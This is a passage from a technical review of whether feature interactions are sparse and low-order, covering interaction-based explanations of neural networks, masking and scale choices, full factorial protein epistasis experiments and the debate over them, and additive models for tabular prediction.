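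The objection is that the fitting itself partly produces this sparsity. For any 1,024 outputs, even random ones, the minimisation has a solution with at most 1,024 non-zero coefficients, so half of the possible interactions can be zero even if the network has no structure. The group usually reports far fewer salient interactions than that, so the fitting is unlikely to explain all of the sparsity, but a count still needs to be compared with the count that the same procedure gives for an unstructured function.

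The method also leaves it unclear which interactions belong to the network. For example, x₁ + x₂ equals (x₁ and x₂) + (x₁ or x₂), since both expressions return 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four masks. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 2 either way, so the method could return two separate effects, two pairwise interactions, or any blend of the two descriptions, even though the function is purely additive.

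Chen and colleagues saw this kind of instability in practice. They ran the minimisation twice on the language model BERT, for a sentence from a set of film reviews, with different starting values for γ. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions were the same in both runs. They attribute the difference to separate local minima with similar losses. But the objective is a sum of absolute values of linear functions of γ, so it is convex, and every local minimum is also a global one. Either many splits are equally good, as in the additive example, or the optimiser stopped before it reached the best one.

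To address this, they fit several networks together. For each set of features, the main penalty applies only to the largest coefficient among the networks, so an interaction that is already strong in one network adds little penalty when it appears in another. This made the lists from different networks overlap more but slightly reduced sparsity. Some of the overlap therefore comes from the joint fitting.

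The method also lets the fit change each output slightly to remove quirks. Li and Zhang suggest limiting each change to 5% of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1%. Unlike R², such a limit bounds the error on every mask, including the one that leaves the input whole. The bound no longer holds once the researcher keeps only the strongest terms.

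In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) acknowledge that a network's inference patterns can be represented in ways other than AND and OR terms. They describe their method as projecting those patterns onto the space of interactions. On that reading, a short list of interactions shows that a compact AND-OR description exists, but the network may compute its output in some other way.

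### What replaces a masked feature

The value used to replace a masked feature can make one interaction look like many. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, prove this for products of the form w(x₁ − δ₁)(x₂ − δ₂)⋯. If each masked xᵢ is replaced with δᵢ, masking any one feature makes the product zero, so the function has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient. If m of the replacement values are wrong, it can have as many as 2ᵐ.

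Ren, Zhou and colleagues give the example w(p − 2)(q − 3) at the input p = 3, q = 4. Masking p with 2 and q with 3 gives one interaction of size w. Masking both with 1 gives four non-zero coefficients, and the Shapley values change from 0.5w each to −w for p and 0 for q. They conclude that the best mask values produce the simplest set of interactions, and they train a procedure to find them.

The Fourier coefficients of the same example point to the opposite choice:

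| Set | Möbius, masked with 2 and 3 | Möbius, masked with 1 and 1 | Fourier, masked with 2 and 3 | Fourier, masked with 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2w | 0.25w | 0 |
| p | 0 | −4w | −0.25w | 0.5w |
| q | 0 | −3w | −0.25w | 0 |
| both | w | 6w | 0.25w | 1.5w |

The values that Ren, Zhou and colleagues call correct give four Fourier coefficients, and the incorrect ones give two. A researcher who chose the mask by Fourier sparsity would prefer the incorrect values.

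The choice of masking value matters for image classifiers too. Ren, Zhou and colleagues measured the strength of the interactions that remained or newly appeared after masking as a ratio to the strength of the original ones, so lower is better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ratio was 1.17 for masking with zeros, 0.42 for blurring and 0.30 for masking with the average value. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, zeros did better than the average value, at 0.66 compared with 0.80. Learned values had the lowest ratio on both datasets, 0.22 on MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10.

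Selecting a mask this way has some justification, since a good replacement should switch off the patterns that contain the feature and add no new ones. But the result is circular as evidence that networks have sparse interactions, because the procedure searched for the mask that makes those interactions simplest.

### What counts as one feature

Zhang's group runs the network on all 2ⁿ masks of n features. This limits n to about ten, so the researchers have to choose which parts of the input can vary. For images, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer of the network into 25 blocks and pick the ten with the highest average activation. They never mask the other 15, so a "fully masked" image keeps 60% of its blocks. For text, they select meaningful phrases by hand. Lou and colleagues pick ten words from each prompt, excluding those with little meaning of their own, such as articles, prepositions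 and conjunctions, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Ren and colleagues group the 2,500 points of each 3D object into a handful of parts, such as a wheel or a light.

Grouping features and fixing a background can reduce the number of non-zero coefficients but never increase it. If words are masked in groups, an AND of several words becomes an AND of the groups that contain them, and a Fourier term becomes the parity of the groups that contain an odd number of its words. A word that is always present drops out of an AND and only flips the sign of a Fourier term. Each original term therefore becomes a single term on the new features, and these terms may merge or cancel.

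The reduction can be drastic. Suppose a function gives the parity of the number of unmasked words in a 100-word text. If one masks the words in ten groups of ten, the function becomes constant, because each group changes the number by ten, which is even. If one masks "never fails" as a single phrase, the interaction between its two words becomes part of the effect of one feature. And if only ten words vary in a 40-word prompt while the other 30 stay unmasked, each Möbius coefficient among the ten is the sum of 2³⁰, or about a billion, coefficients of the full prompt.

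Readers may well want explanations in terms of large units, since few people care how two halves of a wheel interact. But a sparse result for ten hand-picked phrases is weak evidence that the interactions among all the words are sparse.

### Log-odds or probability

Ren, Chen, Lou and their colleagues mostly explain the log-odds of a class or of the next word, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability. This choice can remove interactions or create them. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0. On the four masks (neither word, each word alone, both words), the log-odds are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so there is no interaction. The probabilities are 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, which give an interaction of 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.28, because the probability has little room to rise once one word is present.

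Conversely, a function can be additive in probability but not in log-odds. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 are additive, but the corresponding log-odds are 0, 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, which gives the pair an interaction of 0.50. With more than two features, the nonlinear conversion between scales generally produces interactions of every order up to the number of features, although many may be small.

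Log-odds also differ from the logit that Kang and colleagues use for film reviews. With three or more classes, the log-odds of a class are its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Even if every logit is additive in the words, that logarithm usually is not. A language model chooses its next word from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the log-odds of a word can contain interactions that are absent from that word's logit.

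Kang and colleagues base their score for a whole answer on the logarithm of its probability, which turns the product of the words' probabilities into a sum. If one part of a prompt determines the first word of an answer and another part determines the second, the two parts interact in the probability of the complete answer but not in its logarithm.

The scale also determines which interactions look large. A rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.909 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 0.999 to 0.9999. If a model is nearly certain of its answer, the strongest interactions on the log-odds scale may change the probability too little for any user to notice.

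### Which masks enter the error

The usual R² averages over masks that keep each feature with probability one half, so it gives almost no weight to a pattern that needs many features at once. Suppose one word of a 100-word text adds 1 to the output, and twenty other words together add 10, but only if all twenty are present. A random mask keeps all twenty with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so the 20-word AND contributes only 0.04% of the variance. A surrogate that omits it has an R² of 0.9996, but for the full text, which the user wanted to explain, it predicts an output of about 1 instead of 11.

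An estimate from random masks would usually look even better. With 10,000 test masks, the number Kang and colleagues use, the chance that any mask keeps all twenty words is about 1%. If none does, the analyst would see a perfect fit.

The missing pattern is a single coefficient of 10 in the Möbius basis, but about a million coefficients of 0.00001 each in the Fourier basis, all far below any threshold for salience. On the unmasked text, these Fourier terms all have the same sign and add up to 10.

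The result reverses for the same model and text if the masks keep each word with probability 0.95. All twenty words then remain in 36% of masks, and the AND, which was negligible under the first set of masks, accounts for 99.8% of the variance.

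## Experiments in which every combination of factors was measured

Some laboratory experiments measure the outcome for every combination of a small set of factors. With n factors at two settings each, the Fourier and Möbius coefficients can be computed directly from the 2ⁿ measurements, without a trained model. The formulas are the same, with settings in place of masks. Researchers also don't have to invent a neutral value, because both settings of each factor are real, such as an oven at 180 or 200 degrees, or a protein with or without a mutation. These experiments therefore provide the most direct evidence on whether interactions in the world are sparse.

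### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity as working rules

Statisticians call such an experiment a full factorial design. Experimenters often run only a fraction of the combinations, and then they cannot tell some effects apart. Suppose three factors A, B and C each take the values −1 and +1, and the experimenter runs only the four of the eight combinations in which C equals the product of A and B. In those four runs, an effect of C and an interaction between A and B produce the same pattern of outcomes.

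Experimenters settle such cases with three rules of thumb, which *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* takes from the statisticians Wu and Hamada. Effect sparsity is the rule that a relatively small number of effects explain most of the variation. Effect hierarchy is the rule that low-order effects are more likely to matter than high-order ones, so in the example the experimenter would credit C. (This differs from the hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on, which is their third rule, effect heredity.)

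Heredity has a strong and a weak form. Under strong heredity, a model with the three-way interaction ABC must also contain A, B, C and all three pairs. Under weak heredity, it needs only a chain of smaller terms. *Principles and Guidelines for Experimental Design*, part of the documentation for the statistics program JMP, gives the example of B and BC being enough to include ABC.

An analyst who used these rules to interpret an experiment can't then cite the result as evidence for them. The evidence has to come from looking across many experiments. Li's 2006 thesis, *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, quantifies sparsity, hierarchy and heredity among the main effects and interactions in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments.

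The number of effects counted as "active" depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the system. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a factor's two settings has a standard error of 0.5 after 16 runs and 0.025 after 6,400. A true difference of 0.1 would probably be missed in the smaller experiment and almost certainly be detected in the larger one. A post on JMP's community site also says that with enough runs, many and possibly most effects become statistically significant, so sparsity is better understood as a claim about which effects are largest.

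Lenth's method, the usual test for experiments without repeated runs, is also biased towards finding sparsity. With only one measurement per combination, the noise cannot be measured directly, so the method estimates it from the median size of the effects, assuming that most true effects are zero. If a system instead had 15 real effects whose sizes followed a single bell curve, the method would label only about one in twenty of them active, however precise the measurements were. A low share of active effects is therefore weaker evidence of sparsity than the share of variance that the largest effects explain.

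### All 8,192 versions of a fluorescent protein

Biologists call interactions between mutations epistasis, and for some sets of mutations they have measured every combination. In *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019) started from two fluorescent proteins, one red and one blue, that differ by 13 mutations. They built all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations in bacteria, sorted the cells by brightness, and used DNA sequencing to measure how much more common each variant had become among the brightest cells.

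Each effect is an average over all settings of the other mutations and equals the Fourier coefficient multiplied by (−2)ᵏ at order k. At a threshold of P < 0.01, 260 effects of orders up to seven were significant, and they were most numerous at orders three and four. Chance alone would produce about 80 significant effects among the 8,192, including about 24 above order seven. None appeared above order seven, so few of the 260 are likely to be due to chance.

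| Terms kept | Number of terms | R² over all variants |
|---|---|---|
| All significant averaged effects | 260 | 0.98 |
| The 81 largest contributors | 81 | 0.96 |
| The 48 largest contributors | 48 | 0.94 |
| All averaged effects up to order two | 92 | 0.87 |
| Significant effects relative to the blue protein | 31 | −0.04 |

This function is sparse but not low-order. Forty-eight terms of mixed order reproduce it better than the 92 terms of order two or less. Selecting the largest terms doesn't explain the sparsity. If the 8,192 outcomes were random numbers, the 48 largest coefficients would account for about 6% of the variance and the 260 largest for about 20%. Irrelevant mutations don't explain it either, because 11 of the 13 mutations appear in at least one of the 260 terms.

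Poelwijk and colleagues also tested whether the list could be found without measuring every variant. They fitted a penalised regression similar to the LASSO to a random 6–11% of the variants, roughly 500 to 900. The fit estimated the largest terms accurately and predicted the brightness of the full set well. Their prediction score is 1/(1 + SSE/SST), where SSE is the sum of squared errors and SST is the total sum of squares. This score gives higher values than R². For example, a model that always predicts the mean scores 0.5 instead of zero.

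The last row of the table is a Möbius analysis with the blue protein as the reference. In that basis, R² became reasonable only with all terms up to order eleven. Such coefficients can depend strongly on the background. For example, in one reference variant, the mutation Y197R lowers brightness by 0.57, but when the mutation F143S is present, Y197R raises brightness by 0.49, an interaction of 1.06. Adding V45A almost eliminates that interaction, so the three-way term is −1.07. Averaged over all backgrounds, the same three-way term is only −0.29.

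The factor (−2)ᵏ can make high-order effects look more important than they are. Poelwijk and colleagues note that V45A has a small average effect by itself (−0.08) but much larger interactions, such as the −0.29. The corresponding Fourier coefficients have sizes 0.08/2 = 0.040 and 0.29/8 = 0.036, so the two effects explain similar shares of the variance.

Poelwijk and colleagues raised their combined brightness measure to the power 0.44, which they chose so that terms of order one and two would explain as much as possible. Because the choice favored lower orders, it strengthens their finding that higher orders still matter. The exact number of terms depends on that scale, although they report that their conclusions were robust to the processing.

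### Twenty datasets and a fitted curve

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, found simpler relationships in 20 datasets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other molecules. Each dataset has 3 to 16 variable sites and 32 to 160,000 possible variants, at least 40% of which were measured. Some datasets allow all 20 amino acids at a site instead of two.

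Their method, reference-free analysis, is a functional ANOVA whose features are the variable sites. The single and joint effects of a variant's amino acids add up to a score s, which a curve converts to the predicted outcome:

$$y=L+\frac{U-L}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

L and U are the lowest and highest outcomes the protein and the assay can produce, and the fit estimates them along with the effects. The curve reflects that a mutation can't dim a protein that is already dark. Park and colleagues tested each model on variants they had left out of the fit.

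| Highest order in the model | Median R² without the curve | Median R² with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Two | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Three | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the curve, a model of single effects and pairs had an R² of at least 0.92 in every dataset. The functions were also sparse. In every dataset except GB1, between 6 and 44 terms were enough to explain 90% of the variance. GB1 is a piece of a bacterial protein, and the original researchers had picked its sites because they interact.

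Park and colleagues extrapolate that about 10,000 terms would describe a protein with two options at each of 100 sites. This estimate is very loose. It comes from a fitted rule in which the number of terms grows as 5.4·N^0.11, where N is the number of variants. The exponent is uncertain by ±0.07, which puts the result anywhere from about 90 to about 1.4 million terms. The estimate also requires the trend, seen in up to 160,000 variants, to hold up to 10³⁰.

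One of the 20 datasets lets us compare the two analyses. Park and colleagues list its 8,192 fluorescent variants under the name of a jellyfish protein, but its size and design match those of Poelwijk and colleagues' experiment on red and blue proteins, and that study is among the sources of the reanalysed data. In the earlier analysis, terms up to order two explained 87% of the variance. With the fitted curve, single effects explain 57% and pairs 38%, for a total of 95%. The share left to higher-order terms falls from 13% to 5% largely because of the curve, although differences in data processing may also contribute.

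### The dispute over what the curve hides

*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) responds to a preprint that Park and colleagues released in September 2023, and rejects its conclusion that high-order interactions play only a small part. Dupic and his co-authors had produced several of the datasets that Park and colleagues reanalysed.

Some of the disagreement is about the reference point. Park and colleagues show that coefficients computed by subtraction from a single reference protein predict badly, with a median R² below 0.2 at orders one to three. Dupic and colleagues agree that this method is poor, but reply that most of the original studies instead fitted the coefficients by least squares, which averages over many backgrounds. When each site has two options, coding them as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1 gives different coefficients but the same set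 of possible models at each order, so the best-fitting model and its R² are the same.

Both sides illustrate their case with essentially the same function, which returns 1 when two mutations are both present and 0 otherwise. Relative to the unmutated protein, neither mutation has an effect alone, and their interaction is 1. A least-squares fit without an interaction gives each mutation an effect of 0.5 and explains 67% of the variance. Park and colleagues conclude that regression distorts reference-based coefficients, while Dupic and colleagues use the function to show that one landscape has two correct descriptions. Both are right about the arithmetic, and neither point changes how well a model of a given order predicts. The two descriptions are no longer equivalent when the fit penalises large coefficients, as Dupic and colleagues note. Park and colleagues used such a penalty in their published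 analysis, but they report that it didn't cause the simplicity they found.

The fitted curve matters more. Suppose three mutations each add 10 to a hidden score that starts at −25. With none, one, two or three of them, the score is −25, −15, −5 or 5, which a logistic curve converts to an outcome of 0.000, 0.000, 0.007 or 0.993. An experimenter who ignores the curve sees an AND of three mutations, while one who fits it finds three single effects and no interaction.

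An antibody dataset comes close to this extreme. Researchers measured how strongly 65,536 variants of the antibody CR9114 bind to an influenza B protein, and 99.9% of the variants sat at the floor of the measured range. Single effects explain 1% of the variance without the curve and 97% with it. Park and colleagues interpret the floor as a limit of the protein or the assay. Dupic and colleagues argue that such a floor often indicates strong high-order interaction, because binding may require several mutations that do nothing alone. They object that the curve assigns variants binding strengths too weak to be physical and then maps these onto the floor. Measurements at the floor cannot distinguish the two accounts, and only about 65 variants lie above it.

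Across the 20 datasets, the curve helped more when fewer variants lay within the measurable range. For models with only single effects, the rank correlation between how much the curve helped and how many variants were in range was −0.93. Park and colleagues say this supports their interpretation, but an AND of many mutations would also leave most variants at the bottom of the range.

The two groups' simulations check for different errors. Park and colleagues generated data with only third-order effects and a curve, and models limited to single and pairwise effects correctly explained nothing. When they generated data without a curve, the fitted curve had no effect. Dupic and colleagues also generated data without a curve, using single effects and four pairwise interactions, but the errors of a single-effects model still looked like a curve. An analyst could easily mistake those interactions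 for a limit of the instrument.

Dupic and colleagues also argue that the curve is unjustified when the outcome is already a binding energy, since these energies should add without any transformation. In their earlier work, a similar transformation changed the best order of the model by at most one. They recommend measuring the instrument's nonlinearity directly, or using a regression that treats values at the floor as "this low or lower".

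Even where the two groups agree on R², they differ about how important high-order terms are. For the binding of CR9114 to another influenza strain, Dupic and colleagues found that a fifth-order model predicted best, and some fifth-order coefficients reached 0.5 with an error of about 0.005. Such a coefficient can matter a lot for a particular variant. But its Fourier counterpart is 0.5/32, or about 0.016, and it adds only the square of that, 0.00024, to the variance across all variants. A few such terms would leave R² almost unchanged, though all 4,368 possible fifth-order terms would add about 1 to the variance if they were all that large.

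The particular variants matter in evolution, for example. The 13 mutations can be introduced into the blue protein one at a time in 6.2 billion different orders. Poelwijk and colleagues found that only about 136,000 of these paths, or 0.002%, keep the protein at least as bright as its red parent at every step. A model with a high average R² could still get many of those paths wrong.

Park's group repeated its position in *Response to "Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple"* (2024) that high-order interactions contribute negligibly in every dataset. It also maintains that the claim of equivalence leaves out how differently the two approaches divide up the causes of an outcome. This answers the argument about reference points but does not settle what lies below the measurable range.

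Sparsity is a safer conclusion than low interaction order. Poelwijk and colleagues found a short list of important terms without fitting an S-shaped curve, and Park and colleagues found short lists when they fitted one. The claim that pairwise interactions are nearly enough depends much more on the curve, since the median R² at order two falls to 0.87 without it.

### Why short lists can still be hard to find

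Finding the terms of a sparse function may take many measurements. In the model of Park and colleagues, ten single effects account for 90% of the variance in the influenza B dataset, but identifying them took about 16,000 random variants because nearly all variants gave similar measurements. An equally large dataset on a different antibody, with almost every variant in the measurable range, required 99 variants. Across all but the three smallest datasets, the number needed ranged from 0.2% to 25% of all variants, with a median of 5%. Park and colleagues conclude that random sampling will not work for large proteins in which most variants are non-functional.

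The evidence from longer sequences is therefore less conclusive. Otwinowski and Nemenman (2013), in *Genotype to Phenotype Mapping and the Fitness Landscape*, analysed a 75-letter stretch of bacterial DNA that controls a gene, using a large sample of mutated versions instead of all combinations. Single mutations accounted for about two thirds of the explainable variance and pairs for about 7%, and they found no evidence of third-order terms. About a quarter of the explainable variance is left over, and a sample cannot show whether it comes from a nonlinear scale or from many remaining interactions.

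For such sequences, researchers now often train a model on the variants they have measured. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* (2021) trains a network in a way that encourages a sparse spectrum. If this improves predictions for unseen variants, that is some evidence that the true interactions are sparse. The trained network's sparse spectrum is not itself evidence, because the training encouraged it.

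### The choice of factors and ranges

Experts choose which factors to vary, and their choices can make effects look more or less sparse. Engineers tend to leave out factors they expect to be irrelevant, which makes the remaining effects look less sparse. Protein researchers often pick sites that matter for function or that differ between related proteins. The choice of sites can matter a lot. Researchers chose the sites in GB1 for their interactions, and it was the only dataset that needed far more terms than the rest.

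These experiments also vary few factors. Sixteen variable sites are a small part of a protein with more than 200, and holding the others fixed merges interactions, just as leaving most of a prompt unmasked does. Dupic and colleagues point out that adding or fixing a site changes all the averaged coefficients. Park and colleagues acknowledge that keeping most of the protein constant probably preserved its overall shape, and that larger libraries might reveal high-order interactions that determine how a protein folds.

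Varying factors over narrow ranges makes interactions smaller relative to single effects, for a purely mathematical reason. If an outcome varies smoothly and each factor moves by a small amount h, single effects shrink in proportion to h, pairwise interactions to h² and three-way interactions to h³. Halving every range therefore divides the variance from pairs by four and the variance from triples by sixteen, relative to the variance from single effects. An engineer who tests an oven at 180 and 185 degrees may find almost no interactions in a process that has strong ones between 150 and 250.

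## Interactions in tabular prediction

Most tabular data comes from observation rather than designed experiments. A hospital cannot assign patients every combination of age, blood pressure and diagnosis, and when columns are continuous, most combinations never occur. Researchers therefore test for interactions indirectly. They fit a model with no interactions, add interactions between pairs of features, then add interactions among larger sets, and compare each model's error on held-out records with that of an unrestricted model. If a restricted model predicts equally well, they infer that the interactions it leaves out matter little.

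### Additive models as a test

The restricted models are generalised additive models (GAMs), which have the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x])=\beta+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{I\in\mathcal{I}}f_I(x_I).$$

Each f_j is a curve for one column, called a shape function. Each f_I depends on several columns jointly, and the list 𝓘 contains the interactions the model may use. For a numeric outcome, g is the identity function. For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts the probability to log-odds, so the test is for interactions on the log-odds scale.

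The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used GAM. It builds each column's curve from small decision trees, improving one curve at a time in rotation. A heuristic called FAST then chooses pairs of columns by how much they reduce the remaining error. A reader can inspect the whole model, because every term is a curve or a heat map.

Fitting a GAM with every pair of features tests only whether low-order terms are enough to predict the outcome. With 30 columns, the model has 435 pairwise terms. Testing sparsity also requires checking whether the model does well with a few of them.

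### Seven tables at orders one to five

Four years before their survey, Enouen and Liu ran this test on sets of up to five columns in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022). Their method, SIAN, trains an ordinary neural network on all the columns, then scores a set of columns by changing their values in the network's input and measuring the joint effect that smaller sets do not explain. SIAN keeps the sets that score above a threshold and considers a larger set only if about half of its subsets passed, which is a loose form of heredity. A separate small network then learns the shape function for each remaining set.

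For on-off features, Enouen and Liu prove that an idealised version of the score for a set of features is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of that set and of every set that contains it. A pure three-way interaction therefore raises the scores of the pairs within it. The search could find such an interaction where ProxySPEX's greedy trees would fail, provided the first network has learned it.

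The table gives test errors for five datasets, where lower is better. For Higgs (particle collisions) and MIMIC (deaths in hospital), it gives the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. NODE-GA²M is a pairwise GAM that includes every pair of features and is built from differentiable trees. XGBoost is a standard program for boosted trees.

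| Dataset | SIAN, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | EBM | NODE-GA²M | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances Energy | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 1.053 | 1.064 | 1.188 | 0.945 |
| Bike Sharing | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.157 | 0.374 |
| California Housing | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.265 | 0.222 | 0.229 | 0.283 |
| Wine Quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.498 | 0.521 | 0.465 | 0.495 |
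| Song Year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.894 | 0.806 | 0.881 | 0.791 |
| Higgs (AUROC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.811 | 0.740 | 0.823 |
| MIMIC (AUROC) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.840 | 0.826 | 0.843 | 0.844 |

On the appliance, bike and hospital data, models limited to single effects or pairs beat every unrestricted model. The pairwise model for MIMIC was also sparse, using 45 of a possible 465 shape functions. On Wine Quality, even the order-five model did not match XGBoost, and a random forest did better than XGBoost, at 0.439.

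Enouen and Liu conclude that Song Year and Higgs contain important interactions of order six or more, because the unrestricted network beat SIAN at order five. But in their own table, NODE-GA²M, which has no interactions above order two, also beat SIAN at order five on both datasets and closed about half of the gap to the network. Part of that gap must therefore come from how SIAN fits its terms or from pairs that it discarded, rather than from missing higher-order interactions.

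The fitting method can matter more than the interaction order. On Higgs, the two pairwise models EBM and NODE-GA²M differ by 0.113, while raising SIAN from order one to order five gains only 0.031. The choice of unrestricted baseline also matters. SIAN at order one, which is additive, scores 0.771 on Higgs and XGBoost scores 0.740, so someone who compared only these two would conclude that Higgs needs no interactions.

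### Screening interactions out of a trained model

*Meta-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trained model and fits the GAM to that model's outputs instead of the recorded outcomes. The result is therefore evidence about interactions in the model, and about interactions in the world only as far as the model has learned them.

Meta-ANOVA rules out many interactions at once by checking whether a derivative is constant. In the function x₁x₂ + x₃, the derivative with respect to x₃ is always 1, so x₃ interacts with nothing. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which varies, so x₁ interacts with some other feature. The mixed derivative for x₁ and x₂ is constant, so no larger interaction includes both. Choi and colleagues prove that this rule is exact for the true function and estimate the derivatives from small changes to the model's inputs.

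In practice they drop feature sets that score below 10% of the highest score at the same order, and keep at most 300 pairs, 100 triples and 20 four-way sets. Their starting model is whichever of XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network predicts best.

| Dataset | Columns | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to four-way | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (error) | 8 | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.164 |
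| Abalone (error) | 10 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.432 |
| German credit (AUROC) | 61 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| Online news (AUROC) | 58 | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| Letter (AUROC) | 16 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

For Abalone and German credit, the differences are smaller than the standard errors, and the screening kept no four-way sets. Pairwise interactions are not enough for Letter, although the AUROCs look close. The pairwise model ranks 1.2% of cases wrongly, compared with 0.6% with triples added and 0.4% for the random forest.

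Predicting California Housing prices well takes four-way terms. Choi and colleagues standardised the prices, so the errors are roughly the shares of variance left unexplained. These fall from 22% with pairs to 16.5% with four-way sets. Eight columns form only 28 pairs and 56 triples, so the limits on pairs and triples had no effect, and the model may contain nearly all of them. Only the limit on four-way sets mattered, allowing at most 20 of the 70 possible.

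The order of an interaction also depends on how the table encodes location. Latitude and longitude are separate columns, so any effect of a particular neighbourhood is already a pairwise interaction. Enouen and Liu show a three-way interaction between latitude, longitude and population, which would be pairwise if location were a single feature.

### Short lists from a foundation model

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables. It takes the labelled records of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. TabPFN is one such model, trained only on synthetic tables. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, from April 2026, introduces TabDistill, which uses TabPFN to choose interactions for an EBM. TabDistill runs SPEX on TabPFN's prediction for each record,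 with 500 masks and sets of up to three columns. It then counts how often each interaction appears across the records and passes the one to eight most frequent to the EBM.

The paper compares nine ways of choosing interactions on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets. TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 on regression and 3.1 on classification, ahead of FAST at 4.6 and 3.8. In a separate comparison of six models on regression tables, an EBM with only four interactions had an average rank of 2.26 for absolute error, ahead of XGBoost (3.30) but behind TabPFN (1.63), which has no such restriction.

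This is better evidence of sparsity than a GAM with all pairs, because four terms can represent only a few interactions. But average ranks do not show how much accuracy the EBM loses. The tables are also small, with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten columns. Nine columns have 36 pairs, 84 triples and 512 possible masks, so SPEX's 500 masks could include almost all the possible masks.

The short list is not unique either. When TabDistill selected eight interactions from 400 samples instead of 500, an average of 25% of the list changed, compared with 40% for FAST. Yet varying TabDistill's sample size between 100 and 500 had little effect on how well the EBM predicted. EBMs with different interactions can evidently predict about equally well, so an EBM's accuracy is weak evidence that its interactions are the real ones.

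### What equal accuracy can hide

The indirect test can miss an interaction, as it does on the bike data. SIAN had an error of 0.387 without interactions, and adding pairs cut it by two thirds. The unrestricted network's error was 0.374, which differs from that of SIAN without interactions by no more than the variation between runs. An analyst who compared only those two models would wrongly conclude that bike rentals are additive. Rentals peak at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, while on other days demand is steady through the afternoon. The unrestricted network could represent this interaction between hour and type of day but failed to learn it well from 17,379 records.

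A restricted model may also match a good baseline while both miss useful interactions. On California Housing, NODE-GA²M had an error of 0.222 with pairs alone, slightly better than XGBoost's 0.229. The error fell to 0.175 when Enouen and Liu added selected triples to NODE-GA²M.

Noise can hide an interaction from every model. Including an interaction lowers the test error only if the estimate is closer to the truth than zero is. Suppose an analyst divides each column into r bins and estimates an interaction of order k from the average in each of the rᵏ cells. If the noise has variance σ² and the interaction has size μ, each cell needs more than σ²/μ² records. Enouen and Liu derive from this a requirement of about

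$$r^k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

records in total. With ten bins per column and noise variance ten times the squared size of the interaction, that is 1,000 records for a pair, 10,000 for a triple and a million for a five-way interaction. Smooth curves and trees share information between cells and may need fewer. Still, a table like Wine Quality, with 6,497 records, could reveal such a pair and hide an equally strong triple.

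The appliance data, with 19,735 records, are likely too small to estimate any weak pairwise effects that may exist, since adding pairs to SIAN raised the error from 0.718 to 0.763. Consistent with this, the unrestricted network beat every additive model only on the two largest tables, Song Year (about 515,000 records) and Higgs (about 11 million). Some of the low interaction order found in smaller tables may therefore be due to limited data.

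### When correlated columns stand in for an interaction

Correlation can hide an interaction even without noise. Suppose a machine fails only when the air is both hot and humid, so the outcome is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Half of the records are hot and half are humid. The best model with two separate effects depends on how often the conditions occur apart:

| Records with only one of the two conditions | R² of the additive model | Its prediction for such a record (true value 0) |
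|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The machine works the same way in all three rows. As the correlation rises, the additive model's error falls on the recorded data but rises on the records that would reveal the interaction. Masking "humid" alone tests a model on those records, so an unrestricted model might show a strong interaction under masking even though the additive model's test error suggests there is none.

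A second difficulty is deciding how much of the model's output to attribute to an interaction term and how much to the individual features. In the bike model, for example, the function of hour and working day also contains the ordinary effect of the hour. Choi and colleagues point out that even a purely additive function f₁ + f₂ can be written with half of each effect moved into a pairwise term. The predictions stay the same, so we can't use test error to decide which version is right.

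Purification is a fixed rule that moves as much of an interaction as possible into the effects of smaller sets of features. The name comes from a 2020 paper on additive models by Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues. For a pair of features, one subtracts the row and column averages from the interaction's table and adds back the overall average. The parts removed go to the single-feature effects and the constant. What remains averages zero along every row and column, so neither feature alone can account for it.

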